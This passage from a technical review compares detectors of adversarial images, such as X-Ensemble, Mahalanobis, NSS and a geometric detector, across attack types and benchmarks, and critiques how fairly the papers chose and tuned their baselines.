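Mahalanobis and TWS both beat PixelDefend on all five L2 attacks, by between 0.06 and 0.23. Averaged over all eight attacks, Mahalanobis still leads PixelDefend, 0.87 to 0.85. On Fashion-MNIST, PixelDefend has a higher L2 average than TWS, but only because TWS scores 0.80 on untargeted DDN and PixelDefend scores 0.98. TWS is ahead by 0.01 or 0.02 on the other four L2 attacks.

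Whether an attack disturbs what a detector measures predicts these scores better than whether the detector is neural. PixelDefend's likelihood is most sensitive to changes across the whole image, which L∞ attacks tend to make. DeepFool, CW and DDN tend to leave images near a decision boundary, where TWS can detect them, while PGD can use its 100 steps to push an image deeper into the wrong class.

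Targeted attacks usually need larger changes to the input, and all three rival detectors score higher on the targeted versions of CW and DDN. PGD has the same size limit in both versions, and every detector scores slightly lower on the targeted one. These results are consistent with larger changes being easier to detect, but gaps of 0.01 mean little because the table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

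### Why the black-box scores are lower

Against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, X-Ensemble scores 0.99 in the grey-box test but only 0.81 in the black-box test. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker having worked on a different network from the one the detectors protect.

That can't be the whole explanation, because PixelDefend's L2 average also falls, from 0.78 to 0.72, even though it doesn't use the target classifier or train on attacks. The images must be harder for it to detect, perhaps because attacking the substitute changes them differently, or because the images that transfer were already close to the VGG11 classifier's boundary and needed little change.

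The mismatch probably does matter for Mahalanobis, which measures the target classifier's activations. An attack designed to disturb another network's activations may leave the target's mostly normal, even when it flips the label. Mahalanobis's average L2 score falls from 0.93 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues consider the lower black-box scores tolerable because far fewer black-box attacks succeed.

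### Detection and the final answer

A better detection score didn't always lead to more correct labels. Wang and colleagues also compared the complete systems, including the stages that try to repair attacked images. Against the five L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 in the grey-box setting, X-Ensemble correctly labelled 72% of images on average and PixelDefend 73%, even though PixelDefend had a much lower detection score. This is presumably because PixelDefend's repair stage can work on images that its detector would miss.

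Both systems detected the three L∞ attacks almost perfectly, but X-Ensemble labelled 53% of the attacked images correctly and PixelDefend 42%. This difference comes mostly from repair. For a system that only rejects suspicious images, the detection scores are the relevant comparison.

Wang and colleagues suggest that X-Ensemble suits complex applications, because its advantage was larger on CIFAR-10 than on Fashion-MNIST. Both datasets contain tiny images, the only kind for which the paper reports detection scores. For a 20-class subset of ImageNet, it reports only the accuracy of the complete systems. On that subset, X-Ensemble was more accurate than PixelDefend against all eight grey-box attacks, with 60–79% of labels correct compared with 47–70%.

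### Were the baselines treated fairly?

Of the three detectors compared with X-Ensemble, only Mahalanobis trained on attacked images. PixelDefend used a PixelCNN that OpenAI had trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, and PixelDefend's scores hardly change in the tests where X-Ensemble trains without most of the attacks.

Wang and colleagues list one group of settings for TWS, with a noise level of 0.01, the same level Yu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. This was a reasonable choice, but CIFAR-10 violates the detector's assumptions whatever the settings. Better tuning might have raised the scores that were near 0.5, though probably not enough to bring them close to the ensemble's.

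Mahalanobis is therefore the fairest comparison, although it uses attacked images only to weight its layers. On L2 attacks against CIFAR-10, it reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for X-Ensemble, which uses five networks. This means Mahalanobis ranks a random clean image as more suspicious than a random attacked one about 6.6% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for X-Ensemble. X-Ensemble does have an advantage, but it looks much larger on the L∞ attacks, where the Mahalanobis scores are surprisingly low.

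Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, had tested the same detector on CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet. They trained the final classifier on a random 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the rest. They also tested LID and a version of kernel density whose second signal is the ResNet's highest class probability instead of dropout. The last row below gives Wang and colleagues' Mahalanobis scores. Wang and colleagues used PGD, while Lee and colleagues used the closely related basic iterative method (BIM).

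| Detector | FGSM | BIM or PGD | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with highest probability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| LID | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Mahalanobis, VGG11 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The two papers' L2 scores agree well, but their L∞ scores differ widely. Lee and colleagues found the L∞ attacks FGSM and BIM the easiest to detect, while Wang and colleagues found L∞ attacks the hardest. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the Mahalanobis detector scored at least 0.99 on FGSM and 0.96 on BIM across two network designs and three datasets.

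The first of at least three possible reasons is the target classifier, since VGG11 may represent attacked images differently from a ResNet. On CIFAR-10, switching from the ResNet to a DenseNet lowered Lee and colleagues' own scores on DeepFool and CW by about 0.08 but barely changed their scores on L∞ attacks.

The attacks may also differ in size. Tramèr lists the published Mahalanobis result with an L∞ limit of 20 brightness steps, while Wang and colleagues allowed 8. Larger changes should be easier to detect.

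A third possibility is that the detector might hide the attack when it nudges each image towards its nearest class. Wang and colleagues report trying noise magnitudes from 0.05 to 0.3. If these refer to the nudge and use the same 0-to-1 scale as the images, the detector moved each pixel by 13 to 77 brightness steps, whereas the attack moved it by at most 8.

The nudge had a large effect when Lee and colleagues tested it on photographs of house numbers, which a CIFAR-10 classifier should recognise as foreign. At a 5% false-positive rate, the distance at the last hidden layer caught 54.5% of the photographs without the nudge and 92.3% with it. Using several layers as well as the nudge raised the figure to 96.4%. The photographs weren't adversarial examples, but a detector this sensitive to its settings is a fragile baseline.

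If Mahalanobis scored as well on the VGG11 classifier as it did in 2018, X-Ensemble's lead on L∞ attacks would disappear, leaving only the gap of about 0.05 on L2 attacks. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether it would, because the classifiers and probably the attack sizes differ.

The 2018 paper is easy to misquote because it describes one figure in two ways. Its introduction gives 95.8% as the share of CW images that Mahalanobis catches at a 5% false-positive rate, but its results section gives 95.8% as the AUROC. The second is more likely to be right because the results table is labelled that way. An AUROC of 0.958 doesn't imply a detection rate near 95.8% at a 5% false-positive rate.

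### A broader comparison

Lee et al. and Wang et al. each compared a detector of their own with rival detectors. Researchers usually know how to tune their own method well and may spend less time tuning a rival's. This is hard to correct for afterwards because the papers differ in other ways, such as the size of the attacks.

In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues ran a broader comparison of eight detectors on four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny ImageNet. It covers attackers with full knowledge of the target classifier, attackers who can only query it, and attackers who know its training data but must build a substitute classifier. They present it as the first experimental study of its kind. Carlini and Wagner had earlier broken ten detectors with attacks designed to defeat them, but didn't compare how well the detectors performed.

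They also released their test framework and started a public benchmark, so that other researchers can add detectors and rerun the tests. A shared framework solves part of the baseline problem, because every detector can be tested on the same attacked images. But someone still has to choose each detector's settings, and a detector trained on attacks still has an advantage when the test includes those attacks.

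### A geometric detector and its baselines

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compares a distribution-based, a hand-crafted-feature and a neural detector on CIFAR-10. The three are baselines for the paper's new detector, which examines an image's neighbours in two different spaces.

The first space holds the activations of the target network, where clean images of the same class cluster together. The second holds the pixels after rounding. The detector multiplies each brightness value by a power of ten, then rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime number, depending on a secret bit. For example, multiplying 0.38 by 100 gives 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

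An attack should move the image towards the wrong cluster in the first space without changing its neighbourhood in the second space in the same way. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances within one set of points to the distances within another. Three points that are 3, 4 and 5 apart match any other three with the same spacing, even if one set lies in a plane and the other in a space with thousands of dimensions. The detector computes six such measures of mismatch, some from nearby images and some from the centres of larger groups, and a support vector machine uses them to classify the image as adversarial or not.

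Rounding to primes may contribute little to the detector's success. Several of Kaul and colleagues' examples use four digits, so 0.38 becomes 0.3797 or 0.3803. Neighbouring primes below 10,000 are at most 36 apart, so the rounding moves a value by less than one ordinary brightness step. At this setting, the second space is almost the same as the original pixels, and much of the detector's success could come from comparing pixels with activations.

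The guarantee in the title also has conditions. For an attacked image, the central theorem gives a lower limit on the mismatch M, the squared Gromov–Wasserstein distance:

M ≥ 2θ(1 − θ) · (γ − D)² if γ > D, otherwise M ≥ 0

Here the detector's neighbours in the activation space split into a near group and a far group. The share in the far group is θ, the gap between the groups is γ, and the largest distance between neighbours in the rounded space is D. With θ = 0.5, γ = 3 and D = 1, the mismatch is at least 2. If D is 3 or more, the lower bound is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any mismatch. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector catches every attack, and Kaul and colleagues describe their results as local and dependent on explicit assumptions.

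The detector did very well in the experiments. The table shows its accuracy in telling clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones, with a ResNet-18 as the target classifier. MagNet, another baseline, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct clean images. MetaAdvDet is a neural classifier trained by meta-learning, which aims to help a network adapt to new attacks from a few examples.

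| Attack | Geometric detector | Mahalanobis | Feature squeezing | MagNet | MetaAdvDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.0% | 73.8% | 60.9% | 44.7% | 49.6% |
| PGD | 97.8% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 81.0% | 51.1% |
| CW | 97.0% | 73.6% | 86.0% | 56.7% | 51.4% |
| Square | 97.6% | 89.2% | 88.5% | 44.4% | 51.0% |
| A few changed pixels | 97.0% | 51.7% | 51.4% | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 85.7% | 49.8% | 51.7% | 48.6% | 48.2% |
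| Average of all 13 attacks | 96.3% | 69.1% | 67.4% | 56.3% | 49.6% |

The averages reverse the order that Wang and colleagues reported, putting the neural baselines at the bottom, but MetaAdvDet's scores look more like the result of a failed setup than a fair measure of neural detectors. Its accuracy against PGD was 51.1%, and its F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, was 0.25. If half the test images were attacked, these scores mean that it flagged about 16% of attacked images and 14% of clean ones. Metzen and colleagues' much simpler network had done far better on known attacks in 2017. A detector designed to adapt from examples may also do badly if it doesn't receive suitable ones.

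The Mahalanobis detector's scores raise similar doubts. In a second test, with a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, its F1 score was between 0.65 and 0.67 on all six attacks. These scores are no better than the 0.67 that a detector gets by flagging every image when half the images are attacked.

Even with the ResNet, the results disagree with the earlier papers. Kaul and colleagues found PGD much easier for Mahalanobis to detect than FGSM or CW, whereas Wang and colleagues found PGD the hardest of the three and Lee and colleagues found CW the hardest. Different measures can't explain all of this. If 73.8% is the best accuracy that any threshold can achieve on a balanced test with FGSM, the AUROC can be at most about 0.86, far below the 0.999 that Lee and colleagues reported. Either the threshold was poor or the detector performed worse in this setup.

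One pattern carries over from the X-Ensemble comparison. MagNet and PixelDefend, which model clean images with a neural network, detected PGD better than CW. Feature squeezing and TWS, which test how stable a prediction is, did the reverse. The pattern isn't a firm rule, since MagNet also failed on FGSM, which PixelDefend detected almost perfectly.

The geometric detector's lead depends heavily on which detectors it is compared with. Its F1 score was only 0 to 0.09 higher than that of a more recent baseline, the Multiple Perturbation Detector from 2023, across six attacks and two target networks. The geometric detector also needs more computation than simpler detectors, so Kaul and colleagues say it is better suited to high-assurance systems than to those that need an immediate answer.

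### A more robust Mahalanobis score

In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to improve the distance itself. They keep the basic idea of Lee and colleagues but change how the detector describes clean data. They apply the detector to adversarial images and to text that is machine-written, factually wrong or watermarked.

The first change concerns contaminated training data, in which a few mislabelled or corrupted images can distort the estimated spread of a class. Suppose 99 activation values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a single faulty value is 50. The mean of all 100 is then 0.5 and the variance is nearly 26. An attacked image with an activation of 6 would have a squared distance of 36 without the faulty value, but with it the distance is only about 1.2, which looks normal.

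The minimum covariance determinant avoids this by estimating the mean and covariance from only part of the data, often half or three-quarters. It uses the subset whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, a measure of the volume the data fill. With a single activation, this is the subset with the smallest variance, which leaves out the faulty value of 50. A second version discards individual activations instead of whole images, so it keeps the usable part of a partly corrupted example.

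The other change is to give each class its own covariance matrix, where Lee and colleagues used one for all classes. Estimating each matrix separately would require a lot of data, so Zhang and colleagues split the values that relate different activations into a shared part and a class-specific part:

covariance of activations i and j in class k = θᵢⱼ · γᵢⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾

If θᵢⱼ is zero, the two activations are unrelated in every class. Otherwise, the strength and direction of their relation can differ between classes. The model therefore does not assume that all classes have the same shape, though it still describes each class as a single Gaussian. A random projection first reduces the number of activations, and a penalty pushes small values towards zero.

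The estimation uses only clean data, but a binary classifier trained on clean and attacked examples then uses the distance to classify each input as clean or adversarial. Because the distance is its only input, the classifier can learn a threshold but not a new sign of attack. X-Ensemble's networks can learn new signs, so they have more to gain from training on a known attack.

The watermark experiments show a similar trade-off in text. Statistical tests designed for a known watermarking rule had higher accuracy and precision than the distance score, but missed more of the watermarked text. The distance score didn't require the rule, and it could still pick up differences between human writing and machine-written text without a watermark, where the specialised tests had no signal to detect.

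## Experiments with unseen and simultaneous attacks

X-Ensemble's scores on known attacks are mostly 0.98 or higher in the grey-box setting, but these are a best case because a defender can't list every attack in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on only one attack per family, FGSM for L∞ and DeepFool for L2. They also trained two narrower versions, one on FGSM alone and one on DeepFool alone. They compared X-Ensemble only with PixelDefend, which doesn't train on attacks. The table gives the AUROC values for grey-box attacks on CIFAR-10.

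| Attack | FGSM only | DeepFool only | Both | PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, untargeted | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PGD, targeted | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CW, untargeted | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| CW, targeted | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| DDN, untargeted | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DDN, targeted | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| One-pixel | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

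Each version trained on one attack family detects new attacks from that family almost perfectly but does no better than guessing on the other family. The version trained on both families scores at least 0.98 on every L2 and L∞ attack, about as high as X-Ensemble scored when trained on all eight attacks. In the Gaussian example, adding a second specialist also reduced detection of the first attack very little.

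The score of 0.39 is worse than guessing. One possible reason is that DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, while PGD can keep pushing the image deeper into the wrong class. A detector that has learned to flag images near a boundary might then rate PGD images as safer than clean ones. The black-box results fit this explanation. The DeepFool-only version scored 0.70 and 0.78 on PGD images made with a substitute classifier, and those images probably don't go as deep into the target classifier's wrong class.

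Wang and colleagues conclude that L2 attacks differ greatly from L∞ attacks, while attacks within each family are similar. The norm may not be the whole reason, because the two families also differ in strategy, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The L∞ attacks (FGSM and PGD) keep the change to the input within a fixed limit, whereas the L2 attacks (DeepFool, CW and DDN) search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

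The split between families was also much weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The DeepFool-only version scored 0.90 and 0.91 on PGD, and the FGSM-only version scored between 0.73 and 0.93 on CW and DDN. Many pixels in those images are plain black background, where almost any change might stand out.

### A family absent from training

Only the one-pixel attack tests whether the ensemble can handle an unfamiliar family. Here are the scores in all four settings:

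| Setting | X-Ensemble | PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, grey-box | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, black-box | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST, grey-box | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Fashion-MNIST, black-box | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Wang and colleagues take these results as evidence that X-Ensemble adapts to new attacks. X-Ensemble does better than guessing, but in three of the four settings it leads a detector trained without any attacks by only 0.02. Most of its ability on CIFAR-10 seems to come from training on DeepFool, since the version trained only on DeepFool scored 0.77 and the version trained only on FGSM scored 0.51. DeepFool's changes may resemble a few bright specks more than FGSM's do.

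Wang and colleagues didn't run TWS or Mahalanobis in this test, so it says nothing about how hand-crafted features would have coped.

### How the MEAD test works

Granese and colleagues introduced the simultaneous-attack test, called MEAD, in 2022. It groups attacks by norm and limit ε, and counts an image as detected only if the detector flags every version that fooled the classifier, so the least suspicious version determines the result. Suppose four versions of an image score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and a clean image scores 0.4. Tested separately, three of the four versions rank above the clean image, but in the simultaneous test the attacked image counts as 0.3 and ranks below it.

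The groups vary a lot in size. Most L1 and L2 groups contain PGD with four losses (cross-entropy, Kullback–Leibler divergence, Fisher–Rao distance and Gini impurity). The L∞ groups contain FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), each with all four losses, which gives twelve attacks, and two of these groups add a thirteenth. The L∞ limits range from 8 to 128 brightness steps. The largest limit is half the brightness scale, so attacks of that size are not subtle.

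Granese and colleagues tested five detectors. They trained the three supervised ones on PGD images with an L∞ limit of 8 brightness steps and didn't retrain them for other attacks, so most of the test attacks are unseen as well as simultaneous. The table shows averages over the L1, L2 and L∞ groups and a group of rotated and shifted images.

| Detector | Trained on attacks | AUROC, MNIST | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Clean CIFAR-10 images flagged at 95% detection |
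|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | yes | 0.91 | 0.72 | 66% |
| LID | yes | 0.85 | 0.64 | 82% |
| Kernel density with dropout | yes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 95% |
| Feature squeezing | no | 0.73 | 0.66 | 74% |
| MagNet | no | 0.93 | 0.65 | 70% |

Training on one attack gave no general advantage. On CIFAR-10, LID did about as well as the two detectors trained only on clean images, and kernel density did worse. NSS was the best of the five on CIFAR-10, but it would still have to flag two-thirds of clean images to detect 95% of the attacked ones.

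### Why the scores fall

A detector's score under simultaneous attacks can be low because one attack defeats it, or because different attacks defeat it on different images. The average AUROC values for the L1 groups on CIFAR-10 include examples of both.

| Loss that PGD maximised | NSS | Kernel density with dropout | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
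| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Gini impurity | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| All four at once | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Feature squeezing detects three of the attacks well but struggles with the fourth, Gini, so its combined score is close to its Gini score. Kernel density scores at least 0.70 on each attack but only 0.51 on all four together. It must miss different images under different attacks, and these misses add up in the simultaneous test.

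Feature squeezing probably struggles with Gini attacks because its score is the total change in the predicted probabilities. If a confident attack produces probabilities of (0.1, 0.9) and squeezing restores (0.9, 0.1), the score is 1.6. A Gini attack that stops at (0.45, 0.55) would score only 0.9 after the same correction. Granese and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that unsupervised detectors easily mistake images on the decision boundary for clean ones. LID was instead weaker on the other attacks. On the L1 groups, it averaged 0.89 for Gini attacks and about 0.69 for each of the others.

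Oddly, feature squeezing scores slightly higher on all four attacks together than on Gini alone, because the test discards versions that fail to fool the classifier. An image whose Gini version is discarded drops out of the Gini-only test but stays in the simultaneous test if another version succeeded, and the detector may easily detect that version. The two scores therefore come from different sets of images, so small differences between them mean little.

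NSS lost the least of the supervised detectors, about 0.05 in each family. Granese and colleagues attribute this to its features, which measure statistics of natural images that many kinds of attack disturb. But its scores on single attacks were already modest, so part of its stability comes from those scores having less room to fall.

In the two-class toy problem from the same paper, Granese and colleagues also measured how training on several attacks affects a detector's accuracy. A detector trained on cross-entropy attacks had an accuracy of 71% on those attacks and 62% on Gini attacks. One trained on Gini attacks had 87% on those and 63% on cross-entropy attacks. A single detector trained on both had 66% on cross-entropy attacks and 80% on Gini attacks. It was the better choice for a defender who didn't know which attack to expect, but it did worse on each attack than the detector trained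 only on that attack. X-Ensemble lost almost no accuracy when trained on a second attack, perhaps because its networks had more capacity or because its two attack families were easier to tell apart.

None of the five detectors in this test was an ensemble of neural networks.

### NSS against the minimax ensemble

In 2023, Granese and colleagues used the same test to compare NSS with the minimax ensemble, whose four small networks take only the classifier's logits as input. They chose NSS because it had done best in 2022. This is the most direct comparison of learned and hand-crafted detectors on simultaneous attacks.

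NSS, which uses hand-crafted features, clearly beat each of the four networks individually in this test, so any advantage of the neural approach has to come from combining the networks.

The combination beat NSS in 19 of the 24 attack groups on CIFAR-10. The HopSkipJump attack in the table below estimates the gradient from the classifier's predictions. The L∞ rows all combine PGD, FGSM and BIM, plus any extra attack the table names.

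| Attack group | NSS | Minimax ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L1 limit of 10 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| PGD, L1 limit of 40 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| PGD, L2 limit of 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| PGD, L2 limit of 1 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| DeepFool | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| CW, L2 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| L∞, 8 brightness steps | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| L∞, 16 steps | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| L∞, 32 steps, with Square | 0.09 | 0.89 |
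| L∞, 64 steps | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| L∞, 80 steps, with CW | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| L∞, 128 steps | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.89 | 0.83 |

NSS outperforms the ensemble on small L∞ changes, the group at 64 steps, the L2 version of CW and spatial shifts, but by at most 0.06. The ensemble's leads are often larger. On the weakest L1 and L2 attacks, however, both detectors perform close to chance, so a lead of 0.57 to 0.54 has no practical value.

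These results are also relevant to the split between families in X-Ensemble's test. All four networks were trained only on L∞ attacks, yet the ensemble scored 0.91 on PGD with an L2 limit of 1 and 0.82 on DeepFool, so a detector can still work when the norm changes. However, it failed on the L2 version of CW, as did the version of X-Ensemble trained on FGSM.

False alarms remain a problem for the ensemble even where it outperforms the other detectors. To catch 95% of DeepFool images, it would have to flag 55% of clean ones. At the same detection rate, it would flag 41% of clean images in the group with the Square attack and about 9% in the group where it does best.

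### What an AUROC of 0.09 means

NSS had an AUROC of 0.09, which means it rated the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one in 91% of pairs. Its scores therefore do distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but in the wrong direction, whereas a detector with an AUROC of 0.5 ranks them no better than chance.

The Square attack explains nearly all of this. When Granese and colleagues tested the attacks in that group one at a time, NSS scored above 0.99 on every version of PGD, FGSM and BIM at 32 steps, but 0.094 on Square. NSS also scored 0.094 on the simultaneous attacks, so the other twelve made no visible difference. The ensemble scored 0.91 on Square alone and 0.89 on the whole group.

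A plausible cause is that PGD adds fine noise, while Square adds flat patches with sharp edges. NSS first subtracts the local average brightness, so a uniform shift inside a patch almost disappears and only the edges remain. If PGD noise and Square patches move the 18 statistics in opposite directions, a classifier trained on PGD will place Square images even further from PGD images than clean images are. In the Gaussian example, a detector trained on an attack that adds 3 to a number did even worse against an attack that subtracts 3.

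Reversing the detector's verdict would give an AUROC of about 0.91 on Square alone, but below 0.01 on PGD of the same size. To benefit, the defender would have to know which attack was coming, and could then train the detector on that attack instead.

### The effect of training strength

NSS trained on PGD with an L∞ limit of 8 brightness steps, while the ensemble's networks trained with a limit of 32. Granese and colleagues also retrained both methods at six limits, so the two can be compared under matched training.

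| Attack group | NSS, trained at 8 | NSS, trained at 32 | Ensemble, trained at 8 | Ensemble, trained at 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 limit of 1 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| DeepFool | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| L∞, 8 steps | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| L∞, 16 steps | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| L∞, 32 steps, with Square | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

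The ensemble scores higher than NSS in 20 of the 24 groups when both are trained at 32 steps, and in 17 when both are trained at 8. The general result therefore doesn't depend on the mismatch in training strength, but the margins do. NSS hardly changes with training strength, whereas the ensemble's score on L∞ attacks of 16 steps falls from 0.92 to 0.69 when it is trained on weaker attacks.

The ensemble's best training strength also depends on the attack. Training at 8 steps works better against DeepFool, which makes very small changes, while training at 32 works better against most PGD attacks. A defender has to choose the training strength before knowing which attack will come. If Granese and colleagues chose 32 steps after looking at the test scores, the ensemble's published results are somewhat optimistic.

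At every training strength, NSS fails on the group that includes the Square attack, scoring at most 0.34. Training on stronger attacks reduces the problem but does not fix it.

The detectors also differ in their training data, and this mismatch is harder to remove. The ensemble's networks were trained on PGD images made with all four losses, the same four that most of the test groups use, while NSS was trained on a single set of PGD images. Some of the ensemble's lead may come from this variety rather than from its use of neural networks. Training NSS on all four losses would settle this, but nobody seems to have done it.

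### One attack at a time, and a second dataset

The ensemble also beat NSS on most attacks when Granese and colleagues tested them individually. NSS's largest lead was 0.06, on FGSM at 8 brightness steps. Against PGD with an L2 limit of 1, the ensemble scored 0.99 on three of the losses and 0.93 on Gini, compared with 0.84 and 0.79 for NSS. The ensemble's simultaneous score for that group was 0.91, only slightly below its Gini score, so the simultaneous score again depends mainly on one attack.

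On L∞ versions of PGD and BIM at 32 steps or more, both methods score above 0.96, and NSS is usually ahead by less than 0.01. These attacks closely resemble the ones used to train both methods, and hand-crafted features do as well as learned ones on them.

The ensemble looks even better on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. It scored 0.95 on DeepFool, compared with 0.41 for NSS, which was below 0.5 in every L1 group. But some of the NSS figures on SVHN can't be right. On rotated and shifted images, the paper reports that NSS flags 0.2% of clean images when it catches 95% of attacked ones. The detection rate can't fall as the threshold loosens, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95 × 0.998, or about 0.948, but the paper reports 0.912. The same problem appears for L∞ attacks of 16 steps, and it is worse when NSS trains on stronger attacks. The scores may have been calculated incorrectly,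 so the CIFAR-10 comparison deserves much more weight.

NSS is also much faster to train and run. It trained in 3.5 minutes, while each of the ensemble's networks took 1 hour and 45 minutes on the same machine. Checking the largest set of simultaneous attacks took about 4 minutes with NSS and 21 with the ensemble, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each image.

### Adding hand-crafted detectors to the ensemble

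The minimax combiner works with any detector whose output can be read as a probability, so it can include NSS as a fifth member of the ensemble. Granese and colleagues tested this on the five groups where NSS had been the best detector.

| Attack group | Ensemble | NSS | Ensemble with NSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, L2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| L∞, 8 steps | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| L∞, 16 steps | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.964 |
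| L∞, 64 steps | 0.959 | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Rotation and shift | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The five-member ensemble did better than the original in every group. At 8 steps it also did clearly better than NSS, and at 95% detection it flagged 34% of clean images, compared with 60% for the original ensemble and 55% for NSS. The logits and the pixel statistics must therefore contain different information about these attacks.

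Adding feature squeezing helped even more, although it needs no attacked images. It raised the score on the L2 version of CW from 0.53 to 0.86, where NSS had added less than 0.01, and the score on PGD with an L2 limit of 0.25 from 0.57 to 0.76. These attacks change the image very little, and the ensemble had performed worst on them. Feature squeezing improved these results even though the four networks would outperform it on most larger attacks.

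Granese and colleagues chose the groups for both experiments because the original ensemble had lost there. They don't report how adding NSS changes the ensemble's score on the Square attack, where it is most likely to do harm. The minimax score depends on the highest and lowest outputs, so a fifth member that confidently classifies Square images as clean could lower the score even if the other four are right. If the four networks each output 0.95 and NSS outputs 0.05, the exact solution is 0.5. The five-member ensemble might still do well if clean images score lower than that, but this would need to be tested.

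### Response profiles of a vision-language model

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) mixes the three approaches to protect classifiers built on models like CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching images and descriptions close together. To classify a photograph, the model compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a ship" and picks the closest.

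The attacks are designed to change these comparisons with the class names. The detector instead compares the image with a fixed set of general prompts in seven categories, and summarises the similarities in 43 numbers. Of these, 28 describe how strongly the image matches each category. Others measure the Mahalanobis distance of the responses from those of clean images, and how much the responses change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast.

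Another of the numbers measures whether related prompts get similar responses. It links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and adds up

Σ over linked prompts i, j of Aᵢⱼ · (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

where sᵢ is the image's similarity to prompt i and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. If two linked prompts have similarities of 0.30 and 0.28, with a link strength of 1, they add 0.0004. If an attack lowers the second similarity to 0.10, they add 0.04, a hundred times as much.

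A small neural network then learns to separate clean images from attacked ones using the 43 numbers. Like NSS, this method trains a classifier on designed features, but its features describe a neural network's response rather than the pixels.

In the unseen-attack test, the detector was trained on PGD and tested on four other attacks. MI-FGSM is an L∞ attack that adds momentum to repeated gradient steps. AutoAttack is a standard package of strong attacks, used here with the same L∞ limit as PGD. Flow bends the image smoothly instead of changing its colours directly. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for two of the three image networks tested, with the known-attack AUROC in brackets.

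| Attack | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.98 (0.99) |
| MI-FGSM | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.92 (0.99) |
| CW | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Flow | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |

Across three datasets and three image networks, scores on unseen attacks range from 0.90 to nearly 1. The drop is much smaller than X-Ensemble's when it was trained on one attack family. CW and Flow are more informative tests than MI-FGSM and AutoAttack, because the latter two share PGD's norm and size limit. On CW with ViT-B/16, the share of pairs the detector ranks wrongly rises from 0.4% to 9.6%, a large increase for a detector meant to raise few false alarms.

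The paper's baseline, which uses only the classifier's highest class probability and needs no training on attacks, makes the results look less impressive in places. It has a higher AUROC than the detector trained on PGD in 10 of the 36 unseen-attack comparisons, eight of them on Tiny ImageNet. On that dataset, it scores between 0.99 and 1.00 on CW with all three image networks. The baseline is much less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, it scores 0.66 to 0.73 on CW, while the trained detector scores 0.90 to 0.97. The main advantage of the response profile is that it never fails badly in these tests.

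The unseen-attack test doesn't include NSS, Mahalanobis or an ensemble like X-Ensemble, so it doesn't show how the three approaches rank. The full detector runs the image network four times per image, which took about 29 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 6 milliseconds for the highest-probability baseline.

### NeuroTrace and transfer between kinds of attacker

In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) test whether a detector trained on white-box attacks can recognise black-box ones, and the reverse. A white-box attacker here can compute the classifier's gradients. None of the attackers knows about the detector.

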